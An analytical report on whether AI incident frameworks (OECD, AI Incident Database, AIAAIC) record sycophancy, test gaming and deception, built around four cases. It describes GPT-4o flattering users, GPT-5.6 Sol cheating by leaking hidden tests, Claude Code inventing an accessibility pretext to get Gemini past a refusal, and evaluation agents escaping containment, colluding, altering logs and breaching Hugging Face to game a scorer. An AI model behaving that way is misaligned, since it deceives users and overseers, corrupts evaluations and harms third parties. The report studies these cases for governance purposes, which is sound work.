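# Do AI incident reporting frameworks capture sycophancy, test gaming and deception?

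## The misbehavior in question, and four cases to test the frameworks

AI incident reporting is the practice of collecting accounts of what went wrong with AI systems, in a common format, so that developers, regulators and researchers can learn from problems they did not see themselves. The practice comes from older industries. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), incident reporting contributed to major safety improvements in aviation, healthcare and nuclear power by helping companies and regulators spot recurring risks and change how they worked. The people who run the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such accounts, make a similar comparison with transport and say that without a shared record of failures, later developers are likely to repeat them.

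The database's introductory page gives three examples of an incident, each with a victim: an autonomous car kills a pedestrian, a trading algorithm causes a market crash, and a facial recognition system gets an innocent person arrested. Models also misbehave without hurting anyone an investigator could identify. A chatbot flatters its users, a model being tested finds the answer key, or a coding assistant makes up a reason to get past a refusal. This report calls such conduct alignment-relevant misbehavior, after alignment, the field concerned with making models do what people intend. The term covers anything a model does that departs from what its developers or users intend and bears on whether they can trust it, whether or not anyone gets hurt. It is far from obvious that reporting systems that start from harm can cover such behavior.

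### Who collects the reports

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has made the most progress towards a common international form for reporting AI incidents. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which an AI system leads to one of a list of harms, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Countries that adopt the framework would keep comparable records but still decide for themselves how to respond. The OECD also runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which collects incidents and hazards from reputable news outlets. In 2025 the OECD planned to open the monitor to outside submissions too, partly to test the framework in practice.

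The AI Incident Database belongs to a non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone may submit a report, and the site encourages people to do so when in doubt, but human editors decide what goes in. Its numbered incidents had reached 1470 by the end of April 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). The site credits Daniel Atherton, its lead editor, with contributing 902 new incidents, against 93 for the next named person. The database's contents therefore depend a good deal on what one editor looks for.

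Two other collections come up often. The AI Incident Tracker at MIT takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database. Its researchers use large language models to sort the records by type of risk and rate the severity of the harm. The AIAAIC Repository (AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies) is another public list.

The European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, also require developers to report certain incidents to the authorities, though TIME notes that only the most serious or safety-critical ones reach the threshold. Atherton told the magazine that all the reporting so far amounts to "a fraction of the lived realities" of people who experience AI harms. He was describing harms, which give someone a reason to complain, unlike misbehavior without a victim.

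### Sycophancy, test gaming and deception

Sycophancy means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or of their own interests. For example, a user shows a chatbot a business plan that cannot make money, asks for an honest opinion, and is told that the plan is brilliant. A polite reply is sycophantic only if the user loses something by it, even if that is just an accurate answer. The article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes sycophancy as a learned tendency to match responses too closely to the user's point of view, even when that view is false, unethical or harmful. A single flattering reply may look harmless or even kind, and the problem often becomes visible only across many conversations.

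Test gaming means scoring well on a task or evaluation by exploiting how it is graded instead of doing the task as intended. Researchers also call it reward hacking, because during training the grade is a numerical reward and the model's behavior shifts towards whatever earns more of it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives an old example from a boat-racing game. The designers wanted the agent to race but rewarded it for collecting targets, so it learned to collect the same targets over and over and never finished the race. More recent models do this with software tasks. According to OpenAI, most of their shortcuts are simple, such as finding the answer on a public website or in the code's version history.

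Deception means producing false or misleading statements or signals that serve some aim of the model's task or behavior. Using the word does not imply that the model is conscious. Deception differs from plain error, such as getting a date wrong, because the falsehood serves an aim. For example, one model reported win rates and profits from a trading simulation it never ran, which made its work look finished. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) lists this case among incidents that users posted online, and the model admitted to having made up the figures "to sound authoritative". The paper defines "strategic deception" somewhat more narrowly, requiring that the untrue information serve a misaligned goal, meaning one at odds with what the developer or deployer wants.

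Deception is hard to tell from error from the outside, so Shaffer Shane and colleagues instructed the language model that scored their reports to assume a mundane error when in doubt. An admission by the accused model does not settle the question, because a model inclined to please may confess to whatever an angry user accuses it of.

The three behaviors can also overlap. In another incident on the same list, a coding agent repeatedly claimed to have fixed a fault in a dashboard, then fabricated data to make the fix look real "so you'd stop being angry", as it explained. The agent's deception had a sycophantic purpose. Similarly, a model that cheats on a test and then hides the evidence combines deception with test gaming. Filing such cases under a single heading leaves out part of what happened.

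A framework might record realized harm, demonstrated behavior or near misses. Realized harm is a consequence that a real party has suffered. Demonstrated behavior is conduct that someone has shown to occur, whether or not it caused harm. A near miss falls between the two, as an event that could have caused harm but did not. Most of what researchers know about sycophancy, test gaming and deception is demonstrated behavior, and much of it comes from experiments, which are usually designed to keep the risk of harm to outsiders small.

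### Five tests of capture

Suppose a model does something of this kind. Five separate things have to go right before a reporting system has captured it.

Somebody has to report the case, and whether they do depends more on people and their incentives than on any reporting form. The witness may be a user who doesn't bother to report it, an outside evaluator under a confidentiality agreement, or the developer, who may have commercial reasons to keep quiet.

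The event must then meet the system's definition of an incident. An editor or official checks whether it does, and either rejects an event that doesn't or puts it on a lesser list.

Every reporting system describes the cases it accepts using a schema, the set of fields and permitted values that a record must or may contain. A schema can have fields for the date, the industry, the number of people affected and the severity of their injuries, but none for recording that the model lied. A free-text summary may include that fact, if the person filling in the form thinks it is worth mentioning.

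The case also needs a category label, so that a researcher can find every recorded instance of test gaming. Free text is hard to search this way, because one reporter may write "cheating", another "reward hacking" and a third "exploited a bug in the grader".

Finally, the case has to be countable. This is hardest for sycophancy. When one faulty model talks to hundreds of millions of people, that could count as one incident, one per injured user, or one per flattering reply. Without a counting rule, nobody can compute a rate or tell whether the behavior is becoming more common.

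A case never reaches a form if nobody reports it or the definition excludes it. Later failures are harder to notice, because a record exists but the people who need it do not find it. The five tests concern only one kind of content, so a framework made to track injuries could do badly on all of them and still serve its purpose well.

The four cases differ in ways that should test different parts of a framework. Two arose in ordinary use and two in evaluations. The evidence ranges from a screenshot to a forensic investigation. The damage ranges from none identified to a break-in that the victim reported to law enforcement.

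### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began rolling out an update to the model on Thursday, April 24, 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

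VentureBeat (2025) reported that ChatGPT flattered users about virtually any idea and supported delusions and destructive plans. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied. The exchange demonstrates the behavior and how it could hurt someone, but it was not itself an injury because the user was pretending.

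OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through. The company had added a new reward signal to the model's training, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who tend to reward agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well in automated evaluations and in an A/B test, where a small group of users gets the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its launch process, and it launched the update because the other results were good.

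At that time, the safety evaluations that could block an OpenAI release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also had evaluations of hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a launch. It later committed to treating behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the measurements are imperfect.

Another possible explanation is that the model's hidden instructions caused the flattery. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted these instructions, compared them with the version in force after the rollback, and found changes that could account for the behavior. I think a single line of instructions could have this effect, but the comparison proves little. OpenAI had rewritten the instructions on the Sunday night as a remedy, so the two versions would differ whether or not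 the earlier one caused the flattery.

The behavior went against OpenAI's wishes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". He pointed to the section against sycophancy in the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.

OpenAI acknowledged that the model had validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, and that such behavior raises concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. It did not identify anyone who had been harmed. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in a California court, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged and validated his most dangerous thoughts. He died two weeks before the update was released, so the suit concerns GPT-4o in general, not the version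 OpenAI withdrew.

### GPT-5.6 Sol in METR's evaluation of June 2026

In June 2026, METR, a research organization that measures what advanced models can do, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) introduced the model on June 26 as the company's new flagship, at first for a small group of trusted partners. METR wanted to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that it completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR calculates this by giving a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

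Sol cheated too often for this to work. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software, but cautions that the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect the rate.

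The result then depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, for the same model on the same tasks. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the interval runs to more than five years of full-time work. METR regards none of the three values as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the general trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond its rivals.

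METR describes no injury to anyone. The misbehavior damaged the measurement, which matters because developers and outsiders use such figures to judge whether a model is becoming dangerous. OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to instruct another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. Surprisingly, METR took comfort from all this, because misbehavior so overt, which OpenAI had caught and disclosed, suggested that worse tendencies would also come to light. METR wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed much less of this behavior, because they might have learned to hide it.

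The evaluation took place under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post. METR says that it did not change its conclusions or tone in response, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information.

### A coding assistant and a refused transcription

In February 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, asked Google's model Gemini to transcribe a YouTube video. Gemini refused on safety grounds. Claude Code rewrote its request instead of accepting the refusal or telling its user about it. The new request presented the transcription as an accessibility task for people with hearing impairments, and Gemini complied. Shaffer Shane and colleagues, who collected the case from posts on X, classify it as strategic deception.

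Claude Code gave Gemini a false purpose for the task, and a safeguard failed because Gemini accepted it. The summary does not indicate that Claude Code claimed its own user was deaf. It identifies no victim and omits what the video contained and why Gemini initially refused, so a reader cannot tell whether the refusal protected anyone or was an overcautious mistake.

The evidence is thinner than for the other cases. It consists of a user's post and a researcher's summary of it, with no investigation by either company. Shaffer Shane and colleagues designed their screening to mark down jokes, promotional posts and mundane errors, but they concede that some of their reports may be inauthentic. Most evidence from ordinary users will be much like this.

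In another case from the same collection, similar conduct did damage. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 claimed to have saved a user's files to disk when it had only kept them in its working memory. It confirmed this twice when the user asked, and the data was lost. In both cases a false statement made a task appear to go forward, but only the second left a user with a loss to report.

### The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026

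On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its production infrastructure. The agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, and it was still checking whether the breach had touched partner or customer data. It did not know whose model was responsible. It rebuilt the compromised machines, brought in forensic specialists and reported the matter to law enforcement.

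On July 20, OpenAI connected the attack to its own cybersecurity evaluations, and it disclosed its involvement the next day. Its agents had been working under reduced safeguards on ExploitGym, a test in which a model must find a weakness in a piece of software and use it to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet and from each other, but they got around both restrictions. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarizes an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

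The inquiry found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board to help each other cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. To find out why, investigators read the agents' chains of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. The most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it or tamper with it. Other agents were looking for solutions to particular tasks, or for credentials and infrastructure that the whole group could use. OpenAI also names reward hacking as a main cause. It adds that the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

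METR had seen the same conduct in June, a search for a way around the grader, but this time it involved another company's servers. The vocabulary changed with the setting. Fortune's headline for its report on the findings, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), describes an attack, whereas OpenAI's own analysis classifies the motive as cheating. Hugging Face could not have reported cheating in its first disclosure because, as the victim, it could see the intrusion but not the test that prompted it.

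The agents' misbehavior also included some deception. They put a lot of effort into making their cheating look legitimate to the scorer, and some tried to alter the logs of what they had done, but Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The inquiry relied on transcripts that OpenAI supplied, nearly all from a single week, and its agreed scope left out the extent of the security breach. METR and Redwood took no payment for the inquiry.

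Many of the agents already had the answers they needed because they had worked out, by illegitimate means, how the test generated them. They kept going, in some cases for days, because they had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had found the answer. But the version of the scorer that OpenAI was running made no such check, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

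## Which definitions admit an event without harm

Almost any collection of AI incidents would include the intrusion at Hugging Face, because the agents broke into a real company's systems. Whether the other three cases qualify depends on how each framework defines the events it accepts. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025.

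### The entry tests

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, drew on a survey of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws to write the OECD's definitions. An AI incident is an event, a circumstance or a series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of these harms:

- injury or other harm to people's health
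- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The list counts psychological harm as harm to health, and a company's financial losses or damaged reputation as harm to property. The system does not have to be in use, since training a model on proprietary material could infringe copyright. But in every case, someone or something must have been harmed. OECD's *Name it to tame it*, a short introduction to the definitions, has the heading "AI incidents start with harm".

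The definition of an AI hazard covers the same list of harms as that of an incident, but a hazard only has to be something that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards, along with AI-related risks that could lead to incidents. A hazard can lie in a system's design, training or operating context, at any stage of the system's life. Under this definition, the reward signal that OpenAI built from ChatGPT users' ratings could have been a hazard before the company released the GPT-4o update.

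The AI Incident Database accepts or rejects reports under a growing set of rules. The current version of its guide for editors, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. An issue is an alleged harm or near harm that has yet to occur or be detected. The editors do not rule on whether an allegation is true, but they need a source that describes a specific event. They also ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system.

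A third definition, from the AIAAIC Repository, describes an AI incident as "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public" (quoted in Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). The event must also take the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, and it must cause harm or have the potential to. Potential harm is therefore enough, but the other conditions could exclude some sycophancy and deception. Flattery that builds up over thousands of conversations is hardly sudden, and one model's lie to another may not disrupt anything.

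| Term | What the case must involve | Can a harmless case qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | A listed harm that an AI system led to, directly or indirectly | No |
| OECD hazard | Something that could plausibly lead to an OECD incident | Yes |
| AI Incident Database incident | A specific event with an alleged harm or near harm | Only as a near miss |
| AI Incident Database issue | An alleged harm or near harm that has yet to occur or come to light | Yes |
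| AIAAIC incident | A sudden, public disruption, loss, emergency or crisis that causes or could cause harm | Yes, if it takes one of those forms |

### Incidents, near misses, hazards and issues

In their guide, Atherton and McGregor use the example of a factory robot whose arm starts to swing dangerously. If the arm hits a worker, both the OECD and the AI Incident Database would call the event an incident. If someone nearby cuts the power in time, Atherton and McGregor treat the event as a near harm, which makes it an incident in the database, but the OECD would classify it as a hazard.

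Suppose the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down. Atherton and McGregor would usually not count this even as a near harm, because they require something independent of the system to have prevented the injury. It could still be an OECD hazard, because that definition covers malfunctions that could plausibly hurt someone, regardless of what prevented the injury.

An issue does not require an event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives the example of research showing that slight changes to a street sign can fool a machine learning system, a weakness nobody had yet exploited.

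Totals from the two organisations are therefore not directly comparable, because only one counts near misses as incidents. Aviation uses the word differently again. McGregor and colleagues explain that its safety databases reserve "accident" for events with injury, death or sufficient damage, and use "incident" for less serious events.

The database's rule about safeguards matters a good deal for tests of AI agents, because whether the agents' conduct counts depends on how well the developer contained them, even though the conduct would be just as informative either way. If OpenAI's containment had held in July, the agents might have made the same attempts to get out, but an editor would probably have seen a safeguard working as designed. There is still a reasonable case for the rule, since developers block attempted intrusions all the time and a database that recorded each one would soon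 be useless.

### Whether the OECD leaves out near misses

Sidhu and colleagues write that the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not include near misses, and that the OECD's definition is similar. They group both with definitions that depend on realized harm. This is correct about how the OECD uses the word "incident" but misleading about what it collects, because Perset and Aranda explicitly put near misses under hazards, which Sidhu and colleagues do not mention when they discuss the OECD's definition.

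The OECD accepts reports of hazards as well as incidents. Perset and colleagues give both definitions in the common reporting framework, and the form's severity field includes "hazard" as an option. The OECD's news monitor also sorts events into incidents and hazards.

The criticism could still be right in practice, because Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide which incidents and hazards to address. A government would lose the near misses if it adopted only the incident definition, or if it required companies to report incidents but made hazard reporting voluntary.

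Near misses are also only a small part of the misbehavior that causes no harm. For example, nobody came close to injury when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in METR's evaluation, so whether the OECD would accept a report of it depends on what its definition of a hazard covers besides near misses.

### How far "plausibly" stretches

Perset and Aranda do not specify how likely the resulting incident must be, how soon it must happen, or how many steps may lead to it. They describe risk as a function of probability and severity, but their basic definition of a hazard mentions only plausibility. Whoever assesses a report has to work out how the behavior could lead to one of the listed harms and decide whether that is plausible.

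The Hugging Face breach is an incident even under the OECD's definition, which requires harm. The company spent money cleaning up after the break-in, and the OECD counts that as harm to property.

The GPT-4o update could have harmed users' health by encouraging delusions or impulsive plans that they then believed or acted on. Most people would presumably have ignored the flattery, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If the update reached most of them, a bad reaction in one user per million would mean several hundred people. OpenAI itself raised mental health as a concern. Calling the update a hazard doesn't require any particular view about where AI is heading. It may well have been an incident too, because the OECD's definition requires harm but not a named victim. However, someone filing a report without a named victim would struggle to show that the harm took place.

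The published summary of Claude Code's false request to Gemini does not describe the video, so it is unclear whether the request could have led to harm. It could easily have done so if the video explained how to make a weapon, but there may have been no risk of harm if Gemini had refused out of excessive caution.

An assessor could look at the tendency instead of the single event, because a coding assistant that makes up a reason to get past one refusal might do so again when the refusal matters. The OECD's wording allows this, since a hazard can be a "circumstance" as well as an event, and the clarifications mention interactions between agentic systems. But the only evidence for the tendency would be one user's post on X.

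METR's evaluation of Sol has the longest path to harm. The cheating must first distort the estimate of what the model can do. A developer or regulator must then rely on that estimate, so that the model is released with weaker safeguards than it needs. Finally, the model must cause, or help someone cause, damage that better safeguards would have prevented. METR interrupted this sequence early by refusing to treat any of its three figures as robust, but a less careful evaluator might have accepted them.

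Small disagreements about the steps in such a path compound quickly. Suppose one assessor gives each of those four steps an 80% chance of happening once the previous ones have, and another gives each step 30%. The first would put the probability of the whole path at about 41%, and the second at less than 1%. These numbers are invented, but two people could reach opposite answers in this way while applying the same definition in good faith.

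Much of this disagreement depends on what people expect from AI. Someone who thinks that models will become far more capable and harder to supervise will see test gaming as an early version of a very dangerous failure. They may accept a long and uncertain path from the event to harm because the harm would be so large. Someone who expects people to keep checking what models do will see a spoiled measurement that the evaluators noticed and dealt with. The definition does not settle which of them is right, or how to treat a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, which might be well worth reporting even though many officials would call it implausible.

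If METR is right that a sharp drop in overt misbehavior would be the more worrying sign, the more hazardous model could be one that never visibly cheats, and there would be no event to report.

Sol's cheating could also lead to harm more directly, because a model that looks for ways around a grader may search for them on other people's computers. This might have seemed speculative in June 2026. The Hugging Face breach in July shows that it can happen, but the breach is weaker evidence about Sol, because Sol accounted for only a small part of the activity and the agents were taking a hacking test under reduced safeguards. Atherton and McGregor warn their editors about hindsight bias, where a later disclosure makes an earlier risk look obvious, and the warning applies to anyone who now calls the June evaluation a clear hazard.

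Language models make these judgments in the OECD's news monitor. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how GPT-4o mini filters out events that seem unrelated, after which the larger GPT-4o checks whether the rest are incidents or hazards. The models also classify each news article, and if the labels disagree, the event takes the most common one. The result therefore depends partly on how journalists described what happened. Lawmakers can avoid the question of plausibility by naming the conduct itself, as California has done for some deception of developers.

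### What the AI Incident Database turns away

Two years after the database launched, reports that did not qualify as incidents had piled up in its review queue. McGregor and colleagues published three examples. One was a news story about an AI "prosecutor" in China that could supposedly press charges with 97% accuracy; they rejected it because no harm had happened yet. Another warned about deepfakes in online relationships but described no specific case. The third was the street-sign research.

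McGregor and colleagues created the issue tier for such reports. They took the idea from computer security, where a known software weakness has its own entry, separate from any break-in that exploits it. They argue that people should not need to see a break-in before they fix the weakness. The same reasoning applies to a model that is known to cheat or lie. They also argue that if governments start to penalize companies that fail to report incidents, the tier would let a company disclose a problem without presuming it is an incident, and classify it later.

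The current guide keeps this approach. Atherton and McGregor generally treat a vulnerability as an issue until someone exploits it or a real target comes close to harm. They also presume that a failed benchmark, a wrong answer or a hallucination is not an incident if it never gets beyond a test or a private draft and nobody uses it for anything that matters. They treat demonstrations that an attack is possible in a similar way.

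For example, if a model makes up a court case and a lawyer catches it in a private draft, the guide normally treats it as a product error or an issue. If the lawyer files the document in court, it becomes an incident. The classification depends on what the lawyer did, since the model did the same thing in both cases. That makes sense in a record of harm, but it makes the incident list a poor guide to how often models fabricate things.

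On a plain reading, the database would not count Sol's cheating as an incident, because the cheating stayed inside testing and METR caught it. However, editors can set the presumption aside if a concrete event meets the tests for causation and harm, and the cheating did leave METR without a usable measurement. The guide accepts institutions as harmed parties, and its list of harmed interests includes "epistemic integrity", for incidents that materially impair the ability of an audience, institution or process to work from reliable information. An editor could argue that METR's evaluation fits this description, but it would be a stretch. Atherton and McGregor suggest the label for deceptive synthetic media and influence campaigns, and an editor can apply it only to an event that already qualifies as an incident.

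A chatbot's answer does not count as an incident just because it is false or offensive. Editors look for signs such as reliance on the answer, repeated harmful interaction, psychological injury or a credible near harm. The ChatGPT user who pretended to have an eating disorder did not rely on what the model wrote, so that exchange would probably not qualify. The size of ChatGPT's audience would not change that, since Atherton and McGregor, in discussing service outages, warn editors not to use scale as a substitute for harm.

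The issue tier suits the GPT-4o update better because it covers harm that nobody has detected yet. The update reached so many users that its flattery quite likely hurt someone who never connected the harm to the update or never told anyone. The OECD's hazard definition covers only harm that could happen in the future, but part of the uncertainty about GPT-4o is about harm that may already have happened.

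An issue is a lesser form of entry in the database than an incident. It does not get an incident ID, the record where editors name the developer, the deployer and whoever suffered the harm. Claude Code's request to Gemini could be at most an issue, since nobody has identified an affected party. The coding agent that falsely claimed to have saved a user's files would probably qualify as an incident, because the user lost data.

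### Whether deceiving someone is already a harm

The discussion so far has located harm in the consequences of a lie. One could also argue that a model wrongs people as soon as it deceives them, because they can no longer decide on the basis of true information, even if their decision turns out well. If a framework accepted this argument, deceiving a user would qualify as harm without anyone having to link it to a later injury.

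The OECD's list does not include a harm of this kind. Perset and Aranda place misinformation and disinformation under violations of rights, but only "in relation to a breach of fundamental rights". A false statement therefore counts only if it breaches such a right. A model that spreads lies about a named person could meet this condition fairly easily. The agent that reported profits from a trading simulation it never ran meets it less clearly. Countries might differ on whether a ban on misleading consumers protects a fundamental right, so the same lie could be an incident in one country and at most a hazard in another.

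The AI Incident Database faced a related question about facial recognition used on Palestinians at Israeli checkpoints. By 2022 it had received at least nine reports, which the editors were holding until they knew of a case in which the system had misidentified someone. McGregor and colleagues acknowledged the alternative view that the system's existence already affected Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination, even if it made no mistakes. They proposed the issue tier partly so that such reports would not be left out entirely. A chatbot lying to someone is a weaker candidate for a rights violation, because it is less clear which right is at stake.

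A rule that made every deceptive answer an incident would also bring in many doubtful reports, because deception is so hard to tell from error. A narrower rule might be workable, such as one limited to cases where a user asks a model what it has done and gets a false account. This rule would have covered the agent that twice confirmed it had saved the user's files, and would have applied before the data was lost.

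Even a broad rule would leave out much of the misbehavior in the four cases, because the target was often a machine. Only GPT-4o mainly misled its users. Claude Code gave its false story to Gemini and did not tell its user about the refusal. Sol exploited automated tests, and the agents in the Hugging Face breach were mostly trying to fool a scorer.

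## The OECD common framework, field by field

Once an official accepts a case as an incident or a hazard, someone has to describe it so that others can find it and compare it with other cases. Perset and colleagues designed the OECD's common reporting framework for this purpose. Most of its 29 criteria have a set of permitted answers, so whoever collects the reports can use the criteria as fields in a form.

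### From 88 candidates to 29 fields

Perset and colleagues started from four existing resources:

- the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems, which has 37 criteria for describing a system and its setting, whether or not anything has gone wrong
- the AI Incident Database, which had two sets of labels, one with 70 criteria about harm and its circumstances and one with 18 about a system's goals, methods and causes of failure
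- the OECD's portal on product recalls, which uses 16 criteria to describe recalled consumer products from 47 jurisdictions
- the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, which had 27 criteria

Perset and colleagues took 88 candidate criteria from the four resources, grouped them into eight dimensions and selected 29. Ten qualified because at least three of the four resources used them, such as the country, industry and affected stakeholders. The other 19 added details that Perset and colleagues considered essential, such as technical information about the model or figures for the harm.

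| Dimension | Candidates | Kept | Fields in the final framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 14 | 9 | Title; description; relation of the system to the incident; submitter; date; country; supporting material; system name and version; developer or deployer |
| Harm details | 17 | 4 | Severity; harm type; quantity of harm; unintended or wrongful use |
| People and planet | 10 | 3 | Affected stakeholders; impact on human rights; associated AI principles |
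| Economic context | 11 | 4 | Industry; business function; critical infrastructure; breadth of deployment |
| Data and input | 10 | 1 | Link to the training data |
| AI model | 15 | 3 | Link to the model; usage rights; interaction of several AI systems |
| Task and output | 5 | 2 | Task; autonomy level |
| Other information | 6 | 3 | Actions taken; steps to reproduce; additional information |

Perset and colleagues kept 4 of the 17 criteria on harm and 6 of the 30 on data, model and task combined, so the cuts were about as deep for harm as for the AI system itself. The pool of candidates was a bigger obstacle to recording misbehavior than the cuts were. A product recall portal has no use for a field on lying or cheating, so such a field could have met the three-out-of-four condition only if the other three resources all had it. The second condition left more room for judgment, but the candidates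 came from the same four resources, so a behavior that none of them recorded would not have come up for consideration.

Two existing criteria came fairly close to covering these behaviours, but neither became a field of its own. One of the AI Incident Database's label sets covers the causes of AI failures, and the OECD's classification framework covers how people evaluate a system. A field for evaluation methods might have helped researchers find events that involved a test, though it would not have recorded cheating. Perset and colleagues say additional guidelines could cover causes, especially for reporters with privileged access.

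The OECD's experts discussed drafts between February and October 2024. The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group that works with the OECD, approved the text that December, four months before the GPT-4o update. AI researchers had long studied reward hacking by then, but the method drew only on existing classifications and reporting systems, so it included no step for considering that research.

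### What a reporter has to fill in

Seven of the 29 fields are mandatory: the title, the description, the system's relation to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity and harm type. The names of the AI system and its developer are optional. This makes sense for a reporter who doesn't know them, as Hugging Face didn't on July 16, but it also means a report with every mandatory field filled in could describe a lying chatbot without identifying it.

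Six fields, including the description and the steps to reproduce the incident, take free text. Ten let the reporter choose several answers from a list, and two, for breadth of deployment and autonomy, allow only one. Another six are checkboxes, most with a short text box that has a character limit. The remaining five are a date, a field for links and uploads, and fields that combine lists and text.

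Most of the lists end with "other (specify)", so a reporter can almost always give an answer, but anything they type there is free text. The lists of AI principles, industries and countries are closed because they have no such option.

The form works well for the cases its designers had in mind. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, an article that introduces the framework, opens with a woman who lost 830,000 euros to scammers who used deepfakes to pose as Brad Pitt. A reporter could enter her case as an incident caused by intentional misuse, with economic and psychological harm to a consumer, and put the sum in the field for quantities. Someone studying losses from AI scams could then find it easily. The article's other examples include a hiring tool that discriminated against women and a man who spent ten days in jail after a false facial recognition match. In all of them, an AI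 system treated people unfairly or helped someone else hurt them.

### Severity and type of harm

A reporter with no victim to name can choose "hazard" or "serious hazard" in the severity field. The other options are "incident", "serious incident", "disaster" and "other". ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026), a technical specification from a European standards organization, repeats the OECD's definition of a serious hazard as something that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster. Such a hazard could lead to, for example, a death, serious damage to property or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

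The scale therefore grades a hazard by how bad the possible harm is, not how likely it is. A reporter who imagines the GPT-4o update leading to rash purchases would choose "hazard", while one who imagines it leading to a suicide would choose "serious hazard".

Sol's cheating is even harder to classify. An official who finds the path to harm implausible would not accept it as a hazard. If the path seems plausible, the official is probably imagining something very bad and would choose "serious hazard", so few people would have a reason to choose the middle option.

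The severity field allows several answers, so a reporter who suspects that GPT-4o hurt someone but can't prove it could tick both "hazard" and "incident". This would record the uncertainty honestly, but any summary by severity would count the case under both.

Harm type is mandatory too. The options are physical, psychological, reputational, economic or property, environmental, public interest or critical infrastructure, human or fundamental rights, and "other", with no option for "none" or "potential". For a hazard, a reporter would presumably enter the harm that could have followed and use the severity field to show that it didn't. A factory robot that nearly hits a worker would be recorded as a hazard with physical harm, and the GPT-4o update as a hazard with psychological harm.

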